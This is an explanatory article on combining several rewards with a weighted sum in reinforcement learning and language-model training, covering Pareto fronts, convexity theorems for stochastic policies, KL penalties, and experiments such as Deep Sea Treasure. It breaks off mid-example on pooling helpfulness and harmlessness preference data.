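# Combining several rewards with a weighted sum in reinforcement learning and language-model training

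## Several rewards and one training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Most of the algorithms work on a single number at a time, but the people who build a system usually have several goals for it. A company may want its language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind a chatbot) to be helpful, safe, correct and brief. Each of these goals is called an objective and can have its own reward. People usually combine the rewards with a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization, which multiplies each reward by a fixed number, its reward weight, and adds the results.

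Recent systems do exactly this. *O-Researcher* (2026), which trains an agent to write long research reports, uses a reward of the form

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3,$$

with one term for the quality of the report, one for efficient use of tools and one for correct formatting. The quality term is itself an average of smaller weighted sums. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) builds a safety reward in the same way, adding weighted terms for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a first term whose weight stays at one. The choice of numbers had visible effects there. Equal weights gave the best results on two safety benchmarks, while ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable and lowered the final scores.

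### Decisions with one reward and with several

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent (whatever makes the choices) is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model also includes the probabilities of the starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

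A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy may choose at random. The return is the total discounted reward of one run, and the value of a policy is its expected return:

$$V^\pi = E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1} \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the setting with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy starts out almost random. Over many episodes, the agent learns that it gets more reward by heating a cold room and leaving the heater off in a warm one.

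Suppose the owner of the house also cares about the energy bill, so the thermostat receives a second reward of −1 for every step with the heater on. A step in which the room is comfortable and the heater is running then yields the reward vector $(1, -1)$. A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in that its reward function returns a list of numbers, one per objective. A policy's value is therefore also a list, the value vector $\mathbf{V}^\pi$, whose entries are the expected returns on each objective.

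With one reward, we can rank any two policies by their values, unless they tie. When there are several rewards, each policy has a vector of values, and we often can't rank two policies from their vectors alone because each does better on a different reward. The table gives invented figures for five thermostat policies over an undiscounted episode of 100 steps.

| Policy | Comfort | Energy | Pareto-optimal? |
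|---|---|---|---|
| A: heater always off | 10 | 0 | yes |
| B: heat below 68°F | 60 | −20 | yes |
| C: heat below 70°F | 95 | −50 | yes |
| D: heater always on | 20 | −100 | no |
| E: toss a coin at each step | 50 | −50 | no |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. C dominates E because it uses the same energy and gives more comfort. B dominates both D and E. No policy in the table dominates A, B or C, so all three are Pareto-optimal. Moving from any of them to another available policy can improve one objective only by worsening the other. Their value vectors together form the Pareto front, though some writers use the term for the policies themselves. Whether B is better than C depends on how much comfort is worth a unit of energy, which has to be decided outside the decision process.

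### What the weighted sum makes easy

A weighted sum supplies the answer as a list of exchange rates. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it as the inner product of a weight vector and a value vector,

$$V^\pi_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi = w_1V^\pi_1 + \dots + w_nV^\pi_n,$$

where the weights are positive and, by convention, add up to 1. Their example is a mine that yields several minerals. The value vector lists the expected kilos of each, the weights are the prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the money the mine brings in. Here the linear form is literally correct. For comfort and energy it is an assumption, namely that a unit of comfort is worth the same amount of energy however much comfort there already is.

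With weights of 0.5 for comfort and 0.5 for energy, thermostat policies A, B and C score 5, 20 and 22.5, so C is best. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they score 4, 12 and 8, so B is best. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A is best. Every Pareto-optimal policy in this table scores highest for some choice of weights, but in some other problems there are Pareto-optimal policies that no weighted sum would select.

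The great convenience of the method is that the weights can go on at the very beginning, before any learning takes place. The expectation of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expectations, and multiplication by weights distributes over addition. Hence

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbf{w}\cdot E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\Big] = E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{k+1})\Big].$$

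The left side is the weighted value of the policy. The right side is the value of the same policy in an ordinary decision process whose reward at each step is the single number $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. A program that takes the weighted sum of the rewards at every step therefore optimizes the same quantity as one that tracks each objective separately and combines the totals at the end.

This matters because most standard methods rest on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward of the next step and the discounted value of whatever follows. With the weights applied it reads

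$$V^\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(s')\big],$$

the usual equation with a different reward in it. Any ordinary algorithm will do. A familiar theorem carries over as well: in a finite, discounted problem with a single additive reward, some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is optimal, so a weighted sum never forces the designer to use randomness or memory. Other formulas lose this property. If two steps pay $(0,3)$ and $(3,0)$, taking the smaller entry at each step and adding gives 0, whereas the smaller entry of the total $(3,3)$ is 3.

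### Rewards for text

Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness the way one can for room temperature. Developers therefore often learn the reward from human judgements. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model, usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one score. As Lambert sets out, the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers the first is

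$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the parameters of the network (the numbers inside it) to minimize $-\log P$ for the preferred response, averaged over the recorded comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 3 on its own does not mean that a response is good. A weighted sum can still rank responses to the same prompt, because a shared constant shifts all their totals equally.

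Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such a score as its reward. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, samples responses from it, scores them, and updates the model towards responses with higher scores. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and hard optimization against it can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or plain nonsense. Most implementations, still in 2026 according to Lambert, therefore include a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage. With several rewards the quantity to maximize for a prompt $x$ is

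$$E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, after which the penalty is named. A response that the trained model produces ten times as often as the reference model does contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3, before multiplication by $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase the reward.

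Unlike the other terms in the sum, the KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on the response, and it generally makes a stochastic policy the best one. It also makes the absolute size of the weights matter. In the thermostat problem, doubling both weights doesn't change which policy is best, but under a KL penalty, doubling every reward weight has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$.

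Developers often combine learned scores with rewards that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a model trained to reason at length before answering, describes its rewards unusually explicitly. For mathematics and code, the developers added an accuracy reward, which checked the answer, to a format reward, which checked whether the reasoning was between the required tags, with equal weight. Because the model had been mixing English and Chinese, they also added the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. They added this reward directly, and leaving the weights out of a sum is equivalent to setting them all to one. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, which the developers accepted in order to make the text readable.

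That project used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, and the safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe rather than compared. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the corresponding model supplied its score. The balance between the two objectives therefore depended partly on how many prompts of each kind were used in training, which is an implicit weighting.

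### One scored response or many steps

Unlike the thermostat, which acts repeatedly, a chatbot in standard RLHF acts once. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a single-step decision process in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one score. For models that reason in one long response, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, with the prompt and the text so far as the state. Both descriptions give the same return if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting.

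An agent that searches the web, runs code or books a journey acts through tool calls as well as text. Each action changes what the agent encounters next, and the agent usually observes only part of its environment. It can receive rewards for progress on individual steps as well as for completing the task. The training algorithm then has to assign credit among the turns and among the tokens within each turn.

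The distinction affects how freely a developer can combine rewards. When one response receives one reward vector, that vector is the whole return, so a program can turn it into a single number with any formula, linear or not, before passing it to the learning algorithm. When rewards arrive over many steps, a nonlinear formula has the additivity problem described above, but a weighted sum still works.

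### Who knows the weights, and when

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Roijers and colleagues point out that converting a problem with several objectives into that form takes two steps. Someone must first choose a rule that turns value vectors into single numbers, and then construct a reward whose expected sum agrees with that rule. If the rule is a weighted sum, the second step requires no extra work. The first step still requires someone to choose the weights, and how they can do so depends on the situation.

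When the weights are known beforehand, the designer can train a single policy on the weighted sum. Keeping a separate value for each reward can still be useful, because the separate values may be easier to estimate than the combined one in a large problem, and they help diagnose mistakes. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. A single combined value might show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. Separate values could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then decide whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong.

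In other cases the weights become known only after training. For example, a public transport operator might want to reduce both travel time and pollution, and pay for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Replanning the network every morning may be infeasible. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every price, then choose from it once the price is known. For the thermostat, policies A, B and C cover every possible pair of weights. A is best when the comfort weight is below about 0.29, B from there to about 0.46, and C above that.

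The same kind of set is useful when nobody ever states the weights. A committee may be unable to put a number on the scenery that a new railway line would spoil, but still be able to choose between finished plans. Roijers and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario, called decision support, but the computation before the choice is the same.

Weights can also change while the system is in use. Roijers and colleagues mention this as a variant of the unknown-weights case. Hayes and colleagues treat it as a separate scenario and give the example of military purchasing, where equipment takes years to build and successive governments have different priorities. A system with only one trained policy performs poorly after each change until it adapts, while a system with a suitable set of policies can switch to another one.

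This way of sorting problems comes from the utility-based approach. A utility function is a rule, linear or not, that gives how much a whole reward vector or value vector is worth to the user. The approach assumes that somebody always applies such a rule before a policy goes into use, if only in their head. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) concludes that what counts as a solution should depend on what is known about the user's utility. The older, axiomatic approach always takes the Pareto front as the solution, which can require a lot of computation on policies that no actual user would pick.

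Hayes and colleagues criticise the common practice in which an engineer guesses a combined reward, trains, looks at the behaviour and guesses again. They call it a "semi-blind manual process" and object that it leaves engineers deciding trade-offs that others should decide. They cite work on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. An initial study with one hand-made reward got acceptable results, but a later one that tried several utility functions found better policies. This case shows that acceptable behaviour is weak evidence of a good choice of weights, though it doesn't show how much is lost in general.

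In their procedure, the designer first collects what is known about the user's utility and decides which kinds of policy are permissible. The designer then works out which solutions are needed, chooses an algorithm to find them and, if there are several, gives the user a way to select one. If the utility is linear and the weights are known, one policy is enough. If it is linear with unknown weights, the designer needs a best policy for each possible weighting. If the designer knows only that more of each objective is better, the set of policies needed depends on whether policies may choose at random. Patients would probably object to a policy that picks their medicine at random, and ruling out such policies can greatly enlarge the set the designer must compute.

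## Which policies a weighted sum can find

Every Pareto-optimal policy is a best policy for some choice of weights if policies may choose actions at random. If policies must be deterministic, a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front whatever the weights are.

### A policy that no weights select

Suppose an agent has two objectives and three deterministic policies, with value vectors A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10). These letters no longer refer to the thermostat. All three policies are Pareto-optimal. Moving from B to A gains six points on the first objective and loses four on the second, while moving from B to C gains six on the second and loses four on the first.

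Now give the first objective a weight of $w$ and the second a weight of $1-w$. The scores are

$$A: 10w, \qquad B: 4w + 4(1-w) = 4, \qquad C: 10(1-w).$$

B scores 4 for every $w$. When $w$ is at least 0.5, A scores at least 5, and when $w$ is at most 0.5, C scores at least 5. B is therefore never the highest-scoring policy, so a finer search over the weights would not find it.

The reason is easier to see on a graph with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted score $c$ lie on the straight line $wx + (1-w)y = c$, whose slope, $-w/(1-w)$, depends only on the weights. Maximizing the score means moving the line up and to the right, without changing its slope, to the last available point or points it can touch. The line through A and C is $x + y = 10$. B lies below it, because its coordinates add up to 8, so any downward-sloping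 line through B has A or C above it, with a higher score. B is on a nonconvex part of the front. If B were worth (6, 6) instead, it would lie above the line through A and C and have the highest score for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

How much this matters depends on the user. If the user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, nothing is lost, because A or C gives at least as much utility as B. A user who judges a policy by its lower score would rank B first, since its lower score is 4 and the others' is 0, but no choice of weights would select it.

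An early statement of the problem in reinforcement learning is *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008). The paper argues that scalarization has "fundamental limitations" as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies. It also provides three test problems with known Pareto fronts, so researchers can count the solutions an algorithm misses.

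### Experiments with deterministic policies

Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test problem of this kind. A submarine moves through a grid with ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are farther away. One objective is the value of the treasure, and the other is time, with a reward of −1 for each step. The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies, but the Pareto front bends inwards between its two ends, as it does at B.

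*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) tested Q-learning on this problem. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated future reward of every action in every state. The paper's version kept a separate estimate for each objective and combined the estimates with weights when choosing an action. Eleven weight settings, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, produced only two of the ten policies, one from seven of the settings and the other from the remaining four.

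In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) revisited the problem using tuned implementations from a shared software library. They compared the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarization and Pareto Q-learning. Chebyshev scalarization is a nonlinear rule that scores an action by its largest weighted shortfall from a target. Pareto Q-learning needs no weights and learns many non-dominated policies in a single run. They tested the weighted sum and Chebyshev scalarization with eleven weight settings each, and averaged the results over ten trials.

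| Method | Policies found | Hypervolume | Distance from true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 | 0 |

The weighted sum again found only the nearest and the farthest treasure. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in both studies, their discounted returns are (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), with treasure listed first and time second. The two policies tie when the weight on time is about 0.70. The seven settings from 0 to 0.6 therefore favor the far treasure and the four from 0.7 to 1 favor the near one, which matches the split that Van Moffaert and colleagues saw.

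The hypervolume column barely shows that the weighted sum missed every compromise. Hypervolume is the area between the policies found and a fixed reference point, and researchers often use it as the main measure of success. The weighted sum found only two of the ten policies but still got 97% of the true hypervolume, because the reference point, (0, −50), is so far away that the route to the largest treasure accounts for about 770 units on its own.

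Chebyshev scalarization did much better in the older experiment, where it found eight policies. Part of the difference may come from how the policies were counted. Van Moffaert and colleagues credited a single weight setting with as many as six policies, which suggests that they included policies found during training. Shah and Jeewa observed that both scalarized methods found policies during training and later lost them.

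The weighted sum can outperform Chebyshev scalarization. Shah and Jeewa also tested both methods on Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of shape on the way to a goal. Over 64 weight settings, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38 and Chebyshev scalarization reached 49. The paper's results table lists 12 and 9 distinct solutions, respectively, while its text gives 14 and 11. On either count, most of the 64 training runs added no new solution. Nobody knows the true Pareto front of Four-Room, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle that many states, so it is unclear how much the two methods missed.

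All of these results concern deterministic policies. Q-learning sometimes acts at random while it explores, but the policy it produces takes the best-scoring action in each state. If a random choice between the two policies that the weighted sum found is also allowed, none of the eight missed policies is Pareto-optimal. For example, one missed policy is worth (13.71, −8.33). A submarine that heads for the far treasure in 72% of episodes and the near one in the rest also collects 13.71 on average, but with a time penalty of only about 6.5.

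### What random choice adds

The same thing happens to B. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode, and then follows A or C to the end, gets (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. This is called a mixture policy. If it picks A with probability $p$, its value vector is

$$p\,\mathbf{V}^A + (1-p)\,\mathbf{V}^C = (10p,\; 10(1-p)),$$

so $p = 0.7$ gives (7, 3), and other values of $p$ give every other point on the line between A and C. A designer can train A and C with ordinary weighted sums and then set the trade-off through $p$. Whether an average of (5, 5) is any comfort to a person who lives through only one episode, and gets (10, 0) or (0, 10), is a separate question about utility.

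Tossing a coin at every step is a different policy from tossing one at the start. In the thermostat table, a mixture that picks "always off" or "always on" with equal chances at the start would be worth (15, −50), while tossing a coin at every step was worth (50, −50). A policy that randomizes at each step can still match the expected value of any mixture, but it may need different probabilities in different states.

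Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the value vectors of stationary policies (those that look only at the current state) form a convex set if the policies may be stochastic. The straight line between any two points in a convex set stays inside the set, so the front has no inward bends. For more than a decade, researchers had assumed that the set had an irregular shape and that this was why weighted sums missed part of the front.

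Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, explain why the value vectors form a convex polytope in problems that run indefinitely and count the average reward per step. A convex polytope is a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, such as a polygon or a cube. Each pair of a state and an action has a share, which is the fraction of all steps that the agent spends in that state taking that action. These shares cannot be negative, they must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible lists of shares form a convex polytope. The average reward on an objective is the sum of each share times the corresponding reward, which is also linear in the shares. A linear map turns one convex polytope into another, so the value vectors form one too.

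Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved the corresponding result for episodes of fixed length. Their Proposition 4.1 says that the value vectors of stochastic policies form a convex polytope. Proposition 4.2 draws the consequence for weighted sums:

- For stochastic policies, the policies that are best for some set of strictly positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies.
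- For deterministic policies, every policy that is best for some positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may not be best for any weights.

(A summary in the introduction of that paper once says "deterministic" in describing full coverage. Section 4 makes clear that the result is for stochastic policies.)

A policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted score. The converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some such sum, depends on the shape of the set of achievable values. At every boundary point of a convex set, a flat surface can touch the set without cutting into it, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the weights. For a Pareto-optimal point, convexity alone guarantees only that these weights are not negative. On a quarter-circle with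 corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but only the weights 1 and 0 select it. A polytope has flat faces and corners instead of a curve, so the surface can be tilted until every weight is positive.

Another reason to avoid giving an objective zero weight is that the sum then ignores differences on that objective. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action is worth (0.8, 0.2) and another is worth (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first objective, the two actions tie, so an algorithm may return the action worth (0.8, 0.2), which loses 0.5 on the second objective without gaining anything on the first.

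Memory can partly replace randomness. An agent that keeps returning to the same state can alternate between two actions there by remembering what it did last time, instead of choosing at random. According to *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019), D. J. White showed in 1982 that deterministic policies with memory can dominate deterministic policies without it. In 2006, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that stationary stochastic policies are enough for Pareto optimality if all the objectives have the same discount factor. If a designer discounts safety more slowly than speed, the weighted problem is no longer an ordinary decision process with one discount factor, and these theorems do not apply directly.

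A claim that a weighted sum "can find the whole front" is incomplete unless it specifies which policies are allowed. The recent tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) frames the question this way and treats each class of policy separately.

### Why the weights still give poor control

The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist for every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy, but an algorithm given those weights may not return the policy the designer had in mind. With A and C, any $w$ above 0.5 selects A and any $w$ below 0.5 selects C. To get (5, 5), the designer has to set $w$ to exactly 0.5, but at that value A, C and every mixture of them all score 5, so the algorithm may return any of them.

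The same difficulty arises over many steps in a small decision process from Lu and colleagues, which has two states and two actions, $a$ and $b$. In state 0, $a$ gives rewards (1, 5) and $b$ gives (5, 1). In state 1, $a$ gives (10, 1) and $b$ gives (5, 2). After either action, the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. The table gives the values of all four deterministic stationary policies when the agent starts in state 0.

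| Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Value vector | Weight on first objective that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| $a$ | $a$ | (6.5, 8) | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| $b$ | $a$ | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| $b$ | $b$ | (10, 2.5) | none |

The last policy is like B in that none of the other three dominates it, but no weights select it. The other three are the corners of the stochastic front. When the weight moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the best policy changes from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2), so the value of the second objective falls by three quarters. Between weights of 0.17 and 0.49, the best policy does not change.

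The jump does not show up in the weighted score. The best attainable score is about 7.27 at a weight of 0.49 and about 7.36 at 0.51. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that the best score is a continuous, convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. In this example, each linear piece belongs to one corner policy, and the function bends where one policy replaces another. The policy changes abruptly at the bend but the score does not, which is another reason to record each objective separately.

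The second and third policies in the table differ only in state 0. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between their actions in that state, and always takes $a$ in state 1, is worth (9.5, 5), halfway between them. Luo and Pappas proved that this pattern holds for all average-reward problems with finitely many states and actions, provided that no policy can split the process into separate groups of states that the agent never leaves. Corners of the polytope correspond to deterministic policies, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in one state, and randomizing in that state produces every point on the edge between them.

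The probability is not simply the position along the edge, because the two policies may visit the state at different rates. To reach a point that puts a fraction $b$ on the first policy and $1-b$ on the second, the agent should follow the first policy's action in that state with probability

$$p = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2},$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the shares of time that the two policies spend there. If the first policy spends 30% of its time in the state and the second spends 10%, the halfway point needs a probability of 0.75. With more objectives the front has faces as well as edges, and a point inside a face can require randomizing in more than one state. Mixing as many deterministic policies as there are objectives is always enough.

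All policies on a flat face maximize the same weighted sum. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weight vectors select a corner, although almost all Pareto-optimal value vectors lie between corners. Even if a designer knew the right weights for a face, a tiny rounding error would move the solution to a corner. Qiu and colleagues call this a lack of controllability and give it as their main reason for preferring Chebyshev scalarization, which can select individual points on a face.

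Fixed weights make one part of the search easier. With any fixed weights, ordinary state-by-state improvement works, because there is only one number to increase. Looking for Pareto improvements one state at a time can fail. In the example, the policy that tosses a coin in both states is worth (8.25, 5.25). Changing the probabilities in one state alone always helps one objective and hurts the other, so the algorithm would get stuck there, even though a suitable change in both states at once leads to (8.75, 5.75), which is better on both.

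### What a KL penalty changes

The jumps come from flat faces and sharp corners, which a curved front would not have. Lu and colleagues curve the front by adding to every reward a bonus that depends on how the policy spreads its probability over the actions. They use entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus is strongly concave, so a policy halfway between two others always gets more than the average of their bonuses. Their Proposition 5 shows that, with this bonus, each vector of positive weights has one best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights.

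A KL penalty has the same curvature, because its divergence term splits into two sums:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a).$$

The first sum is the negative entropy of the trained policy, and the second is linear in the policy's probabilities. Subtracting the penalty therefore adds an entropy bonus and a linear term. For a language model that receives one score per response, each set of weights then has a unique best distribution over responses, which changes smoothly with the weights.

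Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the reference model produces them equally often. The table shows how often the best policy chooses the first response when the penalty has strength $\beta$.

| Weight on first objective | No penalty | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% | 12% | 48% |
| 0.50 | any | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 88% | 52% |
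| 0.55 | 100% | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 0.60 | 100% | over 99.9% | 73% |

With $\beta = 2$, the policy changes gradually as the weights change. With $\beta = 0.1$, the change is still continuous, but nearly all of it happens when the weight is within a few hundredths of 0.5, so a developer who tried weights in steps of 0.1 would see almost a jump.

The drawback of this smoothness is that a policy that is optimal for the penalized problem may not be Pareto-optimal for the two rewards alone. Suppose we add a third response worth (4, 4), the reference model chooses each response a third of the time, and the weights are equal with $\beta = 2$. The best policy now chooses the third response about 23% of the time, even though it scores lowest, because avoiding it altogether would move the policy too far from the reference. The average result is about (4.77, 4.77), slightly worse on both rewards than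 the available (5, 5).

Lu and colleagues found the same compromise in experiments with simulated robots. Their algorithm, CAPQL, takes the weights as an input and maximizes the weighted reward plus an entropy bonus. They tested it in four environments, with five random seeds each and ten randomly drawn sets of weights at every test. CAPQL did better than earlier weighted-sum methods without the bonus, and its results varied much less between seeds than those of the closest alternative. For a one-legged hopping robot, they tried four bonus strengths, from 0.02 to 0.8. Stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at 0.8.

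### What limited networks change

So far, the set of stochastic policies has included every possible assignment of probabilities to actions. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can usually represent only some of these policies, and the value vectors of the policies it can represent might not form a convex set.

Researchers who apply the theorem can overlook this qualification. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) cites the result of Lu and colleagues to justify using weighted sums. It trains one network that takes a set of weights and outputs the parameters of a robot's policy, and this method had the best overall performance of the three compared across seven control problems. But the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and allows every stationary policy, while the robots' movements are continuous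 and their policies draw each movement from a normal distribution. A normal distribution has a single peak, so such a policy cannot choose "hard left" half the time and "hard right" the other half without often choosing something in between. The results show that weighted sums work well on these robots, but they can't rule out that the weighted sums missed some good policies.

The clearest analysis of limited capacity comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several prediction tasks and training minimizes a weighted sum of their errors. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) studies linear networks with a shared layer of $q$ units and a separate output for each of $k$ tasks. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can fit all the tasks at once, each as well as any linear predictor could. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any positive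 weights reach it. If $q$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks compete for the shared units. In the two cases the paper works out, $q = 1$ and $q = k-1$, the achievable results form a union of $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces. These surfaces can form a valley where they meet, and a balanced solution at the bottom can be Pareto-optimal without minimizing the weighted sum for any choice of weights.

Their formulas can be used to work out an example with three tasks and one shared unit. In this example, the best predictions for the three tasks are vectors of length 1, the inner product of each pair is −0.25, and each task's score is the share of its best prediction that the shared unit captures. A balanced solution scores about 0.36 on every task, and no other solution available to the network dominates it. The network can also favour one task, scoring about 0.83 on it and 0.21 on each of the other two.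 For any weights, at least one of these three lopsided solutions has a weighted score of 0.42 or more, so the weighted sum is never highest for the balanced one. Choosing at random among the lopsided solutions gives an average of 0.42 on every task, which is also better than the balanced solution. Hu and colleagues propose this kind of randomization as a remedy, and it works for the same reason that the coin toss beats B.

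Researchers have disputed whether multi-task learning needs special optimizers, which compute a separate gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) for each task and combine the gradients in a way meant to reduce conflict. One of them, PCGrad, removes the part of each task's gradient that points against another's. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared several such optimizers with a plain sum in which every weight is one. They gave all the methods the same standard regularization, such as dropout and early stopping, which limit overfitting. No special optimizer consistently beat the plain sum on image tasks, including one with 40 labels per face, or on a reinforcement learning benchmark. The plain sum also needs only one backward pass through the network per update, while the computation needed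 by the special methods usually grows with the number of tasks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons had not tuned the plain sum well enough, and that the special methods work partly as regularizers.

Hu and colleagues contrast their findings with this line of work, and in their experiments on a real dataset, some special optimizers reached balanced solutions that the weighted sums did not. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because a method can do very well on average and still be unable to produce a particular trade-off. Kurin and colleagues mostly measured average performance across tasks, for which a plain sum is the natural objective. Hu and colleagues asked whether every possible trade-off can be reached with some choice of weights.

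Neither result transfers directly to a language model trained on several rewards. In multi-task learning, each task has its own output, so the tasks conflict only because they share parameters, and a wide enough network removes the conflict. But rewards for helpfulness and brevity apply to the same response. A larger model may write a better short answer, but it cannot make one answer both short and exhaustive, so part of the trade-off remains at any size. A larger model can also come closer to representing every distribution over responses, as the convexity theorems require. This advantage may not carry over to deployment if developers always take the most probable next token instead of sampling, because the deployed policy is then deterministic and its average results may differ from those of the stochastic policy they trained.

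## Building a weighted mixture of reward models

The results so far depend on every objective already having a reward. For a language model, someone has to build those rewards first, and several of the decisions they make in doing so act as implicit weights.

### One reward model or several

A developer who wants a helpful and harmless model can collect judgements of both kinds and pool them in one dataset to train a single reward model, or train one reward model per objective and add their scores. Pooling needs only one network, and the developer doesn't have to choose how to weight the two objectives. Their relative weight then depends on how many judgements of each kind the dataset contains.

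Suppose a user makes a borderline request, and the two possible responses are an answer and a refusal. People who judge helpfulness prefer the answer 90% of the time, while people who judge harm prefer the refusal 80% of the time. If a share $f$ of the pooled judgements concerns helpfulness, a well-fitted reward model predicts that the answer wins with probability

$$0.9f + 0.2(1-f).$$

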